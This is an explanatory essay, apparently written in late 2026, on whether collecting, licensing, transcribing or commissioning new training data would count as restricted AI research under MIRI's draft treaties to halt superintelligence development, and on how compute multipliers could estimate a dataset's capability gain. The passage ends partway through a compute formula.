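# Does Building a New Training Dataset Count as Restricted AI Research?

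## How training data enters a proposal to halt AI progress

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a training corpus (or training dataset), a body of text, images, recordings or measurements that its developer assembles. Software splits the text into tokens, the units the model processes, which average about three quarters of an English word. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "water boils at 100", it might put most of the probability on "degrees" and a little on "percent". The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more likely next time. Training a large model repeats this over trillions of tokens.

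Developers call this long first run on broad data pre-training. A pre-trained model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant, because a plausible continuation of a question is often another question. Post-training, the later stage, shapes the model for particular tasks. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from a score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, explains that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Pre-training needs large amounts of data, such as web pages, books and computer code, while post-training uses much smaller amounts of purpose-made material, such as a chemist's worked answer to a hard question or a simulated office task with automatic scoring.

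A model's capability depends on compute (the amount of arithmetic used in training), algorithms (the training methods) and data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) treats these as the main drivers of AI progress. They can partly substitute for one another. A developer with a better algorithm needs less arithmetic to train an equally capable model, and a developer who replaces repetitive web text with good textbooks can train one on a smaller corpus. Engineers count the arithmetic in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single steps such as a multiplication.

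### The draft agreement of November 2025

Several groups want governments to stop the development of superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. One of the most detailed proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a model treaty with commentary written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley, California. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues think the risk of human extinction from such a system is too high to accept, and they propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to hold development back, potentially for decades.

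Most of the draft concerns computer chips. Advanced AI training takes thousands of specialized chips that only a few factories make, so inspectors can find and count them. The draft's central rule is a compute cap, a legal limit on the FLOP anyone may use to train a model. The drafters say they would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use the size of the training run as a proxy.

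| Training run | Rule in the draft | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Needs no approval and no monitoring | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, get there in about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer reports the run in advance, with all code and all training data; US and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing | The same sixteen chips would take about two years to reach the top of this band |
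| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, as further training of an existing model | Prohibited | Between 50 and 100 existing models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025 |

The draft also lets the coalition make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Training runs for these uses may exceed 10^24 FLOP if the coalition oversees them.

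The unmonitored band, below 10^22 FLOP, leaves more room for new data than it seems to. By a common rule of thumb, training on one token takes about six operations per parameter, so 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a model that uses 100 billion parameters on roughly 17 billion tokens, or more than 12 billion words, in a single pass. No team of hired specialists writes that much. A company could therefore take a powerful existing model, train it further on everything its experts had ever produced, and stay below the size at which anyone reviews the data. Reinforcement learning would reach the limit sooner, since the model has to generate many attempts at each problem.

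### Why a limit on compute leaves data open

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, says that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development, even if governments set it below the size of today's ordinary runs, because better training data and algorithms would keep improving the models a run of that size can produce.

How long a cap remains useful depends on the speed of that improvement. Scher and colleagues rely on an earlier estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no permission, would match a present-day run of 10^24 FLOP after a little over four years. More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, puts the yearly fall at about sixfold, which shortens the wait to two and a half years. MIRI's *Catch-Up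 Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold yearly fall for the models of 2023 to 2025, which would shorten it to one to two years.

These rates come from years in which anyone could work on the problem, and the steepest describes models catching up with what an earlier model could already do. A halt would presumably slow all of them. The rates also combine gains from data and algorithms. Epoch AI compares capability with training compute and attributes the remaining gains to better software, so a cleaner or richer corpus counts towards the same total as a better training method. The rates alone don't show how much of that total comes from new data.

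Scher and colleagues argue that this steady decline in the compute needed justifies restricting research as well as compute, since otherwise ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and inspectors would have to monitor them too. They also worry about sudden jumps. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to around two years of normal progress, and another such invention might come with little warning. They also worry that someone will find a route to powerful AI that needs few chips from the start. The draft therefore restricts research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect, but permits work on particular applications. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and present it as a necessity.

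The agreement's commentary on the ban is mostly about algorithms. Scher, who is also the agreement's first author, gives data equal standing in the 2026 paper, arguing that a durable halt would have to address all three inputs because progress in one can cancel out a restriction on another. The paper acknowledges that negotiators may struggle to define an improvement in data. Unlike a more efficient training algorithm, a corpus of medical case reports has many uses outside AI, and most of the people who might compile one have never trained a model.

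No such agreement is in force. The drafters say that the political will for it does not exist, and events in late 2026 support that view. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On November 19 President Trump told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). The two presidents did agree on that trip that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but that commitment does not limit training. Today, therefore, a dataset can be classified as permitted or restricted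 only on the basis of drafts.

### Collection, and the people who do it

Collection adds previously unavailable material to a training corpus, filtering selects from text the developer already has, and generation uses a model to write new text. The distinction matters because the three activities involve different people. Filtering and generation happen mostly on computers inside organizations that train models, and the people doing them generally know what the result is for. Collection often happens elsewhere, and often for reasons unrelated to AI.

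Book scanning is the most familiar way to build a new dataset. A university library photographs its nineteenth-century books and uses software to convert the images into searchable text. Licensing provides material that is already digital but restricted by a contract or paywall, as when a newspaper sells a developer access to its back issues. Transcription turns speech into text. For example, a linguist records the remaining speakers of an endangered language and writes down what they say. Expert annotation is a newer business, in which a company pays physicians to write difficult diagnostic questions, along with a rubric, the list of criteria for grading a model's answers. Scientific datasets contain measurements instead of prose, as when a structural biologist determines the three-dimensional shape of a protein and deposits the coordinates in a public database.

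An AI company's suppliers do all of these things too. A contractor who transcribes thousands of hours of podcasts for a developer does the same work as the linguist, with the same software, and produces the same kind of file. Scanned books are useful to both historians and AI developers, and a library that puts its scans online makes them available to both. Funding does not cleanly separate the cases either, because an AI company may pay for a library's scanning in return for a copy, which makes the project both a public service and a supply contract. The protein database is harder still to classify. A model of protein shapes may help to discover drugs without being able to hold a conversation, but a general-purpose model can train on the same measurements as part of a much larger corpus.

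The size of a dataset is only a rough guide to how much a model can learn from it. A scanning project may add billions of tokens of ordinary prose similar to what models have already been trained on, while a few thousand expert-written problems may teach a model something that no web page contains. An official who looked only at size would worry about the scanning project and approve the problems.

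### Who would decide, and what mistakes would cost

Under the draft, the decision would start with an international body, the Coalition Technical Body. Its Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would sort Restricted Research into work that governments must monitor ("Controlled") and work that they must forbid ("Banned"). The division would also answer questions from researchers and organizations about these boundaries and could propose changes to them. Above it would be an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, either of which could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could change the boundaries immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Scher and colleagues compare the division's job to that of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which makes everyday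 decisions about what counts as a nuclear weapons secret.

Each member state would also need its own new or existing agency to keep in touch with people working near the boundary, explain the categories to them and punish violations. This agency would be the point of contact for most librarians and linguists. The draft leaves its procedures to national law.

Officials could also see a dataset when somebody wants to train on it. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP requires a report that includes all the training data, so inspectors would see the dataset then, even if nobody had asked about it while it was being built. The draft gives them supervised access, with a log of what they look at, and forbids them to take the data away.

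If officials are too permissive, models will improve under the same compute cap, and the cap will restrain AI less than intended. The Coalition Technical Body could respond by lowering the FLOP thresholds, but that would burden everyone who trains small models for harmless purposes. A dataset is also hard to recall once copies circulate. Scher suggests guarding the data that advances AI most, such as high-quality simulated tasks for reinforcement learning, but expects this only to delay a secret project at the outset.

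Too strict a decision also does harm. The draft forbids members to assist Banned Research in any way, including by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. If the division put a transcription project in that category by mistake, the university that housed it, the foundation that funded it and the journal that published its results would all be in breach. Scher thinks penalties for restricted research could plausibly include prison, and guesses that the total effort going into frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. The rule is meant to cut research at frontier laboratories, but a university's lawyers, reading the same penalties, might well advise a linguistics department to stop recording even though nobody had ruled against it. Scher calls this danger collateral damage to unrestricted research, and Finke notes that broad limits on AI development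 give up its benefits along with its risks.

Slow decisions can do similar harm. The draft's article on research restrictions requires the division to respond to questions about the boundary but sets no deadline. A library that waits two years for an answer can still scan its books, but a linguist may by then have lost the chance to record a language whose last fluent speaker is ninety.

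## What the draft agreements say about data work

Three published draft agreements are relevant to dataset projects. A 2023 draft treaty would not restrict data gathering. A draft treaty published alongside a book in 2025 could restrict almost any deliberate improvement in training data, however small. Scher and colleagues' November 2025 draft would restrict data work only if it brought a large gain in general ability. All three focus mainly on algorithms and chips, so readers have to work out how the clauses apply to a library or a data company.

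### The 2023 treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in AI algorithms, architectures or techniques that either makes AI more capable or reduces the computing power, data, time or money needed to develop it. A training method that got as much out of one textbook as other methods get out of ten would count, because it reduces the data needed. Scanning ten more textbooks would not count, even if it made a model more capable, because it adds data without advancing the technique.

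The definition has no effect because none of the treaty's obligations uses the term. Miotti would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and require safeguards from developers of systems trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, but would not restrict research. States would meet at least once a year to review the limit, because better algorithms and other improvements are expected to keep reducing the compute a dangerous system needs. If better data made models stronger, the remedy would be to lower the cap, and the treaty would not require permission to build a dataset. Individual states could still add their own rules, including rules based on something other than FLOP.

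### The broad wording

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has a companion website with a full draft treaty. Article II defines "methods used to create frontier models" as the broad set of methods used in AI development. Its open-ended list of examples includes data curation and data generation, along with network architectures, training algorithms and optimizers (the rules for adjusting a model's parameters). The definition covers post-training but excludes anything that does not change a trained model's parameters, such as a prompt.

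*Article VIII* then designates as Restricted Research any improvement to these methods that would raise a model's capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It sets no minimum size for the improvement. If an engineer wrote a better filter for duplicate web pages that let a developer reach the same test score with 1 percent less compute, the filter would be Restricted Research. The article has no exemption for medicine or science. Meeting any one of its listed conditions is enough, and none of them is limited to frontier research. The defender of a small project could still argue that the project is nowhere near the frontier, because the article's opening says its purpose is to prevent research that advances the frontier of AI capabilities.

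The drafters explain the breadth in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which prints the same text with commentary. They write that the ban has to cover all research that might make AI more capable or cheaper to train. They mention development, deployment and use separately because the present division of training into stages may not last, and they give the example of AlphaGo, the Go-playing system of 2016, which does not fit neatly into those stages. The notes on the two articles give no reason for listing curation and generation, and their main example of a dangerous advance is the transformer, an algorithm. The drafters say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and they offer the text as an illustration. They also concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers. A close reading of any single word in the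 text therefore supports only limited conclusions.

### The narrow wording

Article VIII of the November agreement sets a higher standard than the book's treaty for restricting a new training method. The method must concern general-purpose AI systems, and it must either "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to develop them. The filter that saves 1 percent would not be restricted.

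The article also states the application-specific exemption in two slightly different forms. Its first paragraph leaves unrestricted any research that focuses on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery or industrial automation, and "does not advance general cognitive capabilities toward ASI levels" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The second paragraph permits and encourages application-specific AI research that does not advance general cognitive capabilities at all, with examples including drug discovery, materials science, climate modeling and robotics for specific tasks. A drug-discovery dataset that also made a chatbot slightly better at chemistry would pass the first paragraph's test but perhaps fail the second's. It should still be lawful, because the first paragraph determines what the agreement restricts.

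Article II of the agreement still contains the old definition of "methods used to create frontier models", which includes data curation and generation, but Article VIII no longer uses that phrase. It refers instead to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems", which the agreement does not define. An official could argue that the drafters meant the same thing but changed the wording, or that they deliberately left data out. The first argument seems stronger, because training a model ordinarily includes choosing its data, but the text does not settle the question.

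Scher and colleagues do not explain the change of wording clause by clause, but they aim to keep the restrictions as narrow as possible so that useful specialized models can still be built. They also hope for negligible collateral damage outside AI, even if the rules must be "somewhat broad within AI". Most people who collect data work outside AI, so they would benefit from this approach. However, the notes on Article VIII repeat the book treaty's statement that the prohibition must cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train. An official who used the notes as a guide would apply the restrictions almost as broadly as the earlier wording did.

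The revision also restricts some research by its predicted effect instead of its category. The book's treaty restricts all research into forms of AI other than machine learning, whereas the agreement restricts such research only if it would advance towards superintelligence. This is fairer to harmless work, but someone has to predict a project's effect in advance. The drafters prefer numerical caps for compute because they say these preempt disputes over "qualitative language". For research, they use "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically" without attaching figures to them.

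The wording has changed slightly since November 2025. The current version of the full paper calls the forbidden category "prohibited" instead of "Banned", with the same effect, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) uses the new word. In July 2026 Scher and colleagues published the paper in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) conference. That version changes "banning" research to "prohibiting" it in a heading, but doesn't change the rules on data. It includes only the main text and refers readers to the full paper for the articles themselves.

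| | 2023 treaty (Miotti) | Broad wording (book's treaty, 2025) | Narrow wording (Scher and colleagues, November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of data | A cost that better algorithms reduce; no rule depends on it | Curation and generation listed as methods | Still in the definitions, but Article VIII does not use the defined phrase |
| Gain that triggers a restriction | None; only training is limited | Any | Significant gain in general capability, or dramatic saving in compute |
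| Exemption for particular applications | Not needed | None in Article VIII | Yes, if general capability does not advance |
| Who can change the rule | States, at a yearly conference | A majority of a 15-member council | The Coalition Technical Body, subject to a US or Chinese veto |

### Is gathering material a method?

None of the drafts mentions data collection. Engineers usually use "curation" to mean filtering, removing duplicates and deciding how much of each source to use. Archivists also use it to include acquiring the material, and a strict official could adopt that broader meaning. The open-ended list in the book's treaty would allow that reading.

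Still, the more natural reading treats a new corpus as an input. Both versions of Article VIII restrict improvements to methods, and a library that photographs its books with scanners it already owns does not improve any method. The scans may improve some model, but so may cheaper electricity, and generating electricity is not considered AI research. Neither draft defines "research", but routine scanning or transcription is hard to describe as research into AI. Article I of both drafts also obliges states not to permit "activities" that materially advance towards superintelligence. That obligation covers activities "as described" elsewhere in the text, so whether it applies to a dataset depends on Article VIII.

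A corpus is hard to treat as a mere input because choosing what to train on is part of the method. Suppose a developer adds the library's books to its training mix, drops some poor web text to make room, and gets a better model. It has improved its curation, which is Restricted Research under the broad wording. The restricted act is the developer's choice of data, not the library's scanning, which happened earlier and for other reasons. An official can therefore allow the scanning without agreeing that any developer may train on the scanned books. Scher's later paper on verification considers controls at the point where developers use the data.

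Some data collection also involves research into methods. A company might train dozens of small models, each on a different kind of book, find out which kind helps most, and then scan only that kind. The experiments are research into data selection, whether or not the scanning counts as research. Purpose can also matter, because the narrow wording restricts training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the compute thresholds. A company that designed a small, dense corpus to get as much as possible out of a run just below 10^22 FLOP, where no one reviews the data, would come close to falling under that clause even if its corpus contained nothing new. It could argue that a corpus is not a training method, but whether the clause applied would depend on how closely the company had fitted the training to the data.

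### Do paid experts generate data?

A physician whom a company pays to write a hard diagnostic question and a reference answer is generating data in the plain sense of the words, because the text is new. A data company would no doubt point out that AI developers often use "data generation" more narrowly, for text that a model writes. But the book's treaty explicitly covers post-training, where most expert-written material is used, and it would be odd to restrict practice questions written by a model but not better ones written by a physician.

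Even so, Article VIII covers only improvements. Writing another thousand questions in an existing format would repeat an existing method, while creating a new kind of rubric that allowed automatic scoring of medical advice for the first time would improve one. But if the thousand questions made a model measurably better, an official could still treat the expanded set as improved data generation, because the wording is broad and nothing in the text rules this out.

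Under the narrow wording, the purpose of the questions matters more. A physician's questions would be exempt if they were written for a program that reads chest X-rays. If they were written for a general chatbot, they would not be exempt, but they would still be lawful unless they significantly raised the chatbot's general capability. A dictionary of an endangered language, which has no AI application, would also be outside the exemption but lawful.

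### Controlled and Banned

Both drafts sort Restricted Research into Controlled and Banned, and only Banned work has to stop. A Controlled project may continue, but the government must make the work available to the Research Controls division for review. The difference is large for a data company, because a Controlled project might mean only regular reports, a visiting inspector, and perhaps difficult discussions with a publisher whose licence does not allow outsiders to see its archive.

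Neither draft contains criteria for deciding a project's status or sets a default status while the division decides. US nuclear secrecy law, by contrast, restricts weapons information until an agency releases it. The enforcement articles require each country to impose penalties that deter people from conducting Restricted Research, a term that includes Controlled research. The drafters presumably meant to penalize only Banned research and undeclared Controlled research, but the articles don't say so.

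Work outside both categories can also come under scrutiny. The division may place auditors in organizations whose projects are hard to distinguish from Restricted Research. A company that supplies expert-written data to AI developers fits that description fairly well. The book's treaty also allows monitoring of the employment and whereabouts of researchers in adjacent areas. The November agreement allows monitoring of their employment but omits their whereabouts.

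### Helping Banned Research

Both drafts ban assisting Banned Research, in nearly the same words. They list funding, hosting, teaching, publishing, procuring, supervising, supplying controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration as forms of assistance. Under either draft, someone can violate the ban without doing any AI research or knowing what the help is for.

The obligation falls on states, so a private library or data company would be liable only under the national law that puts the agreement into effect. A public library or state university is more exposed, because its government may be answerable for what it does. What counts as assistance depends on which activity is Banned. If the division banned a dataset project itself, then paying for it, housing it and publishing the data would all be assistance. If it banned only a developer's use of the data, the question would be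 whether the supplier had assisted the developer. A company that builds a corpus to order for a Banned project plainly has. A library that put its scans on the open web years earlier, for historians, has assisted the developer only in the loose sense of having made the material available to everyone.

Licensing is a harder case. A newspaper that sells its back issues to a developer does not know what experiments the developer will run on them, and the text has no exemption for suppliers who lack that knowledge. However, the only supplies on the list are "controlled tools or chips", and an ordinary newspaper archive is neither, although the list is not exhaustive. The drafters also give a limited reason for the clause, which is to catch projects split between countries, such as a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. They do not mention suppliers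 of general material. An official following that reason would leave the newspaper alone unless the newspaper knew, or had good cause to know, that its customer was doing Banned Research. It would be better to write that condition into the clause.

### Who may change the meaning

The drafts deliberately leave the definitions open. The drafters expect the list of restricted topics to need updating as AI changes, and a determined developer could use a closed list to see exactly what to avoid. Both drafts therefore let the Research Controls division interpret and modify the categories.

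The drafts differ on who can overrule it. The book's treaty gives neither the United States nor China a veto. Its council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If they cannot agree within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides, so a stricter definition of data curation could take effect over American objections. The November agreement has a gap that the book's treaty lacks. It lets the Coalition Technical Body propose changes to the technical definitions in a list of articles, but the list leaves out Article VIII. This is probably a mistake, since Article VIII itself provides for changes to its categories and MIRI describes the division as the owner of the restrictions.

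The obvious objection is that scholars won't know which datasets are restricted. A historian who wants to transcribe parish registers can't tell whether the result would "significantly increase" anything, and the meaning of the phrase may change halfway through the grant. Even specialists find the boundary difficult, and Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that telling benign AI work from dangerous AI work is a particular problem for verification. Scholars who are unsure what is restricted will tend to avoid permitted work too.

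The historian can ask the Research Controls division whether the project is restricted, and can also request a change to the definition. This is a real safeguard, because it lets the historian learn what the law means before facing prosecution. But neither version of Article VIII requires the division to publish its answers, makes them binding on national courts, or protects a project begun under an answer that later changes. Researchers also have no deadline for a reply comparable to the five days the November agreement gives states to answer an inquiry about their compliance.

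To show that monitoring is feasible, Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Those figures don't include librarians, lexicographers, newspaper archivists or court reporters, and an office sized for AI researchers could not answer questions from all of them individually. It could cope if it published rulings on whole classes of work, for instance that digitizing printed books with existing equipment is unrestricted. The drafts would allow such rulings but do not require them.

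### Questions to put to the text

The clauses can be applied in the following order. The last question needs asking whatever the answers to the others.

1. Has the Research Controls division already ruled on this kind of project, or has its parent body changed the boundary by emergency order in the past thirty days? A current ruling counts for more than the reader's own interpretation.
2. Is the project research into how to choose or create training material, or does it gather material by established means? Routine gathering falls outside Article VIII on the more natural reading of both drafts. Paid writing of training material may count as data generation, so it goes on to the next question.
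3. Is the material meant for a general-purpose model? Under the narrow wording, work for a specific application is exempt if it does not advance general capability. The broad wording has no such exemption.
4. How much would it improve a model? Under the broad wording any gain is enough. Under the narrow wording the gain must be significant, or the saving in compute dramatic, and the official needs an estimate.
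5. Did anyone design the dataset to get around the compute limits? If so, the narrow wording may restrict the work even where the gain is modest.
6. If the project is Restricted, is it Controlled or Banned? A Controlled project can continue under monitoring.
7. Who will receive the data, and is any of them known to be doing Banned Research? Supplying such a recipient may count as assistance even if the project itself is unrestricted.

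## Estimating how much capability a new dataset adds

The November agreement restricts data work only when it brings a significant gain in general capability or a dramatic saving in compute, so officials applying the agreement need to estimate the gain. Engineers' standard unit for such estimates is the compute multiplier, but they have rarely applied it to newly collected data because most published experiments compare ways of filtering web text that developers already had.

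### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier is the factor by which a developer would have to increase FLOP to match the new data or method using the old one. For example, a developer spends 10^21 FLOP training a model on a standard mix of web text and the same amount training another on a mix that includes a new corpus, and the second model scores higher. The developer then trains larger models on the standard mix and needs 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP to reach that score, so the new corpus has a multiplier of 1.3.

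An ablation is an experiment that trains the same model with and without one ingredient. To turn the result into a multiplier, researchers do several runs of different sizes on the old data and plot loss against compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The points lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, so L is roughly proportional to C^−α, where L is loss, C is compute and α is the steepness of the line. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses this relationship to find C_old, the compute at which the old data would have produced the loss that the new data produced with C_new. The multiplier is C_old divided by C_new.

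Those researchers removed data to make models worse at a chosen subject. The line for that subject became flatter, so the filtered models fell further behind as compute grew. Adding a corpus on a subject the web barely covers probably has the reverse effect. Its multiplier on that subject could be large and could grow with the size of the run, while the model's general scores hardly move.

Epoch AI defines effective compute as the FLOP of a training run multiplied by the compute multiplier. A run of 10^24 FLOP with a multiplier of 2 performs like a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP on the old data. A compute cap limits only the actual FLOP.

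A multiplier can also combine a gain from better software with a gain from larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it, a multiplier of about 3.3. If it instead ran the 2026 methods at the 2025 size, 10^25 FLOP, the old methods might need only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, a multiplier of 2.5. The rest of the apparent gain came from the larger run. Because runs cannot grow under a cap, an official should ask for a multiplier measured at a fixed run size.

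### Data against algorithms, 2019 to 2025

The most direct comparison of data with algorithms appeared in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, researchers chose one openly published model recipe (the architecture and training settings) and one public corpus. The recipes ranged from OpenAI's GPT-2 to the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which draws on scrapes of the whole web and keeps the pages that a trained classifier predicts will improve a model.

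The researchers crossed recipes with corpora, so that a 2019 recipe was used with 2025 data and a 2025 recipe with 2019 data. They trained the combinations from scratch with five amounts of compute between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. For each combination they looked for the best split of compute between parameters and tokens, and they tuned the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the parameters. They scored every model on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. They did not compare the models by loss on their own corpora because each corpus would have been a different test.

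At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, or 1.51x a year (one standard deviation either side: 1.45 to 1.57). Six years of better model recipes gave 3.7, or 1.24x a year (1.19 to 1.29).

But when the researchers improved the recipe and the corpus together, they measured only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. That is a third of the 44x that multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 would suggest. The benchmark scores combined more predictably, since adding a data effect to a model effect explained 88 percent of the variation among the combinations. An official therefore can't assume that the product of two datasets' separate multipliers is their joint effect.

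The 12.0x figure provides little evidence about the effect of collecting new data. Most of the corpora are different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so the experiment mainly measured how much better engineers became at extracting, cleaning and choosing text that was already available. The researchers did not test new high-quality sources, expert-written material or model-generated text. They also point out that the supply of text they were filtering is finite, which limits how long such gains can last.

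One corpus in the experiment, The Pile, did resemble a collection project. Released in 2020, it combines 22 sources, including medical papers, legal opinions, patents and parliamentary proceedings. It did much worse than the older and smaller OpenWebText. This did not surprise the researchers, because OLMES consists mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English web prose, and patents and court judgments do little to prepare a model for them. They expected The Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs, where its greater size would help. The Pile's multiplier is also extrapolated, which adds error. A corpus that looks worthless on one benchmark might look valuable on another, and an official who reads only a general score would not know whether that was the case.

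The models were also tiny. The largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the draft's cap. A small model can store little of its training data, so low-quality text harms it more. The researchers suspect that careful selection matters less for a large model because it has more capacity.

### Whether data or algorithms drive progress

Estimates of total progress are much higher than 1.57x a year. Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was 10x a year including post-training, with an 80 percent range of 2x to 50x. At 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Epoch AI doubted that algorithms alone could have produced a gain that large, since the two models have broadly similar designs, and it considered two explanations.

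One explanation is better data. Epoch AI credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for it, that developers have moved from barely sorted web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do. Companies now spend billions of dollars on such material. Comparisons between models also support it. Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with nearly the same architecture, though this comparison is informal because compute, the amount of text and its quality all changed at once.

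Much of this data gain comes from generating data rather than collecting it. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. Accounts of the small model's efficiency usually leave out the compute used to train the large one. Existing large models would still exist under a halt, so developers could keep using them to write training text without collecting text from libraries or getting help from linguists.

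The other explanation is that a few algorithms become more valuable as runs grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design for processing text. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same loss at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating this trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000x. The other large gain came in 2022, when developers stopped following a rule that gave models too many parameters for the amount of text they read. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats this change as the correction of a single mistake. Gundlach et al. attribute 91 percent of the efficiency gains up to the largest runs of 2025 to the transformer and this change.

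The estimate relies on a long extrapolation, from experiments at 10^18 FLOP and below to runs a hundred thousand times larger. The paper's figures for 2012 to 2023 also fall about 3x short of an earlier estimate of total progress. Better data selection might explain the gap, but so might better tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens) or many small inventions, and the paper does not claim that data accounts for it.

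The two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. The September 2026 study deliberately left out both of the large gains that Gundlach and colleagues found, which came from the transformer and from a better balance of parameters and text. Its earliest recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, and every recipe got its best balance. The results roughly agree on the smaller algorithmic changes since then. Gundlach and colleagues found that these gave less than 10x in total, and the September study found 3.7x. The two groups also measured performance differently. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on held-out text, which better training data may improve much less than it improves answers to exam questions.

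If a cap froze the size of training runs, algorithmic gains that depend on growth would probably shrink, and data would account for a larger share of the remaining progress. According to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organization Forethought, the algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues studied became 21,400x more efficient from 2017 to 2025 as runs grew, but would have become only 155x more efficient if runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought concludes that a firm cap would hold better than its drafters assume and that the case for banning research is therefore weaker. This reasoning does not apply to data filtering, which helps small runs more than large ones, so the gains from filtering should persist under a cap.

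According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Jared Kaplan's December 2026 post, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had come to dominate the growth of model capability. The account does not define algorithmic progress, but Kaplan probably includes data in it. He contrasts it only with the total compute of a training run, and if those are the only two categories, a better corpus has to count as algorithmic progress. His statement is therefore not good evidence that datasets matter little.

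### Five years of data gains under a cap

Suppose that the cap stays at 10^24 FLOP and that data keeps improving at 1.51x a year, the rate in the September 2026 study. After five years the multiplier is 1.51^5, or about 7.9, so a run at the cap performs like a run of 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP on today's data. Runs at the cap would pass DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, before the end of the third year. The study's error range gives a five-year multiplier between 6.4 and 9.5. If the multiplier instead grew sixfold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* for all kinds of software progress, it would reach nearly 7,800 after five years.

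The figure of 7.9 could be too high because the web is finite, the benefits of filtering shrink in larger models, and a halt would remove many of the people who do the work. It could also be too low, since the study left out synthetic and expert-written data and progress may have sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organization METR, examines figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The models' log-perplexity on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Those figures do not show whether data, algorithms or larger runs caused the change, but they do show that a rate from 2019 to 2025 may describe 2026 poorly.

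The 7.9 figure is a forecast of the gain from better filtering. Refusing every scanning and transcription project in the coalition would therefore barely change it, although governments could cancel the gain by lowering the cap as filtering improves. The contribution of a new collection is additional and needs to be calculated separately.

### How many tokens a capped run can read

Two formulas give the token budget, the amount of text a run can read within its compute cap. The first is the rule of six operations per parameter for each token:

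C = 6ND,

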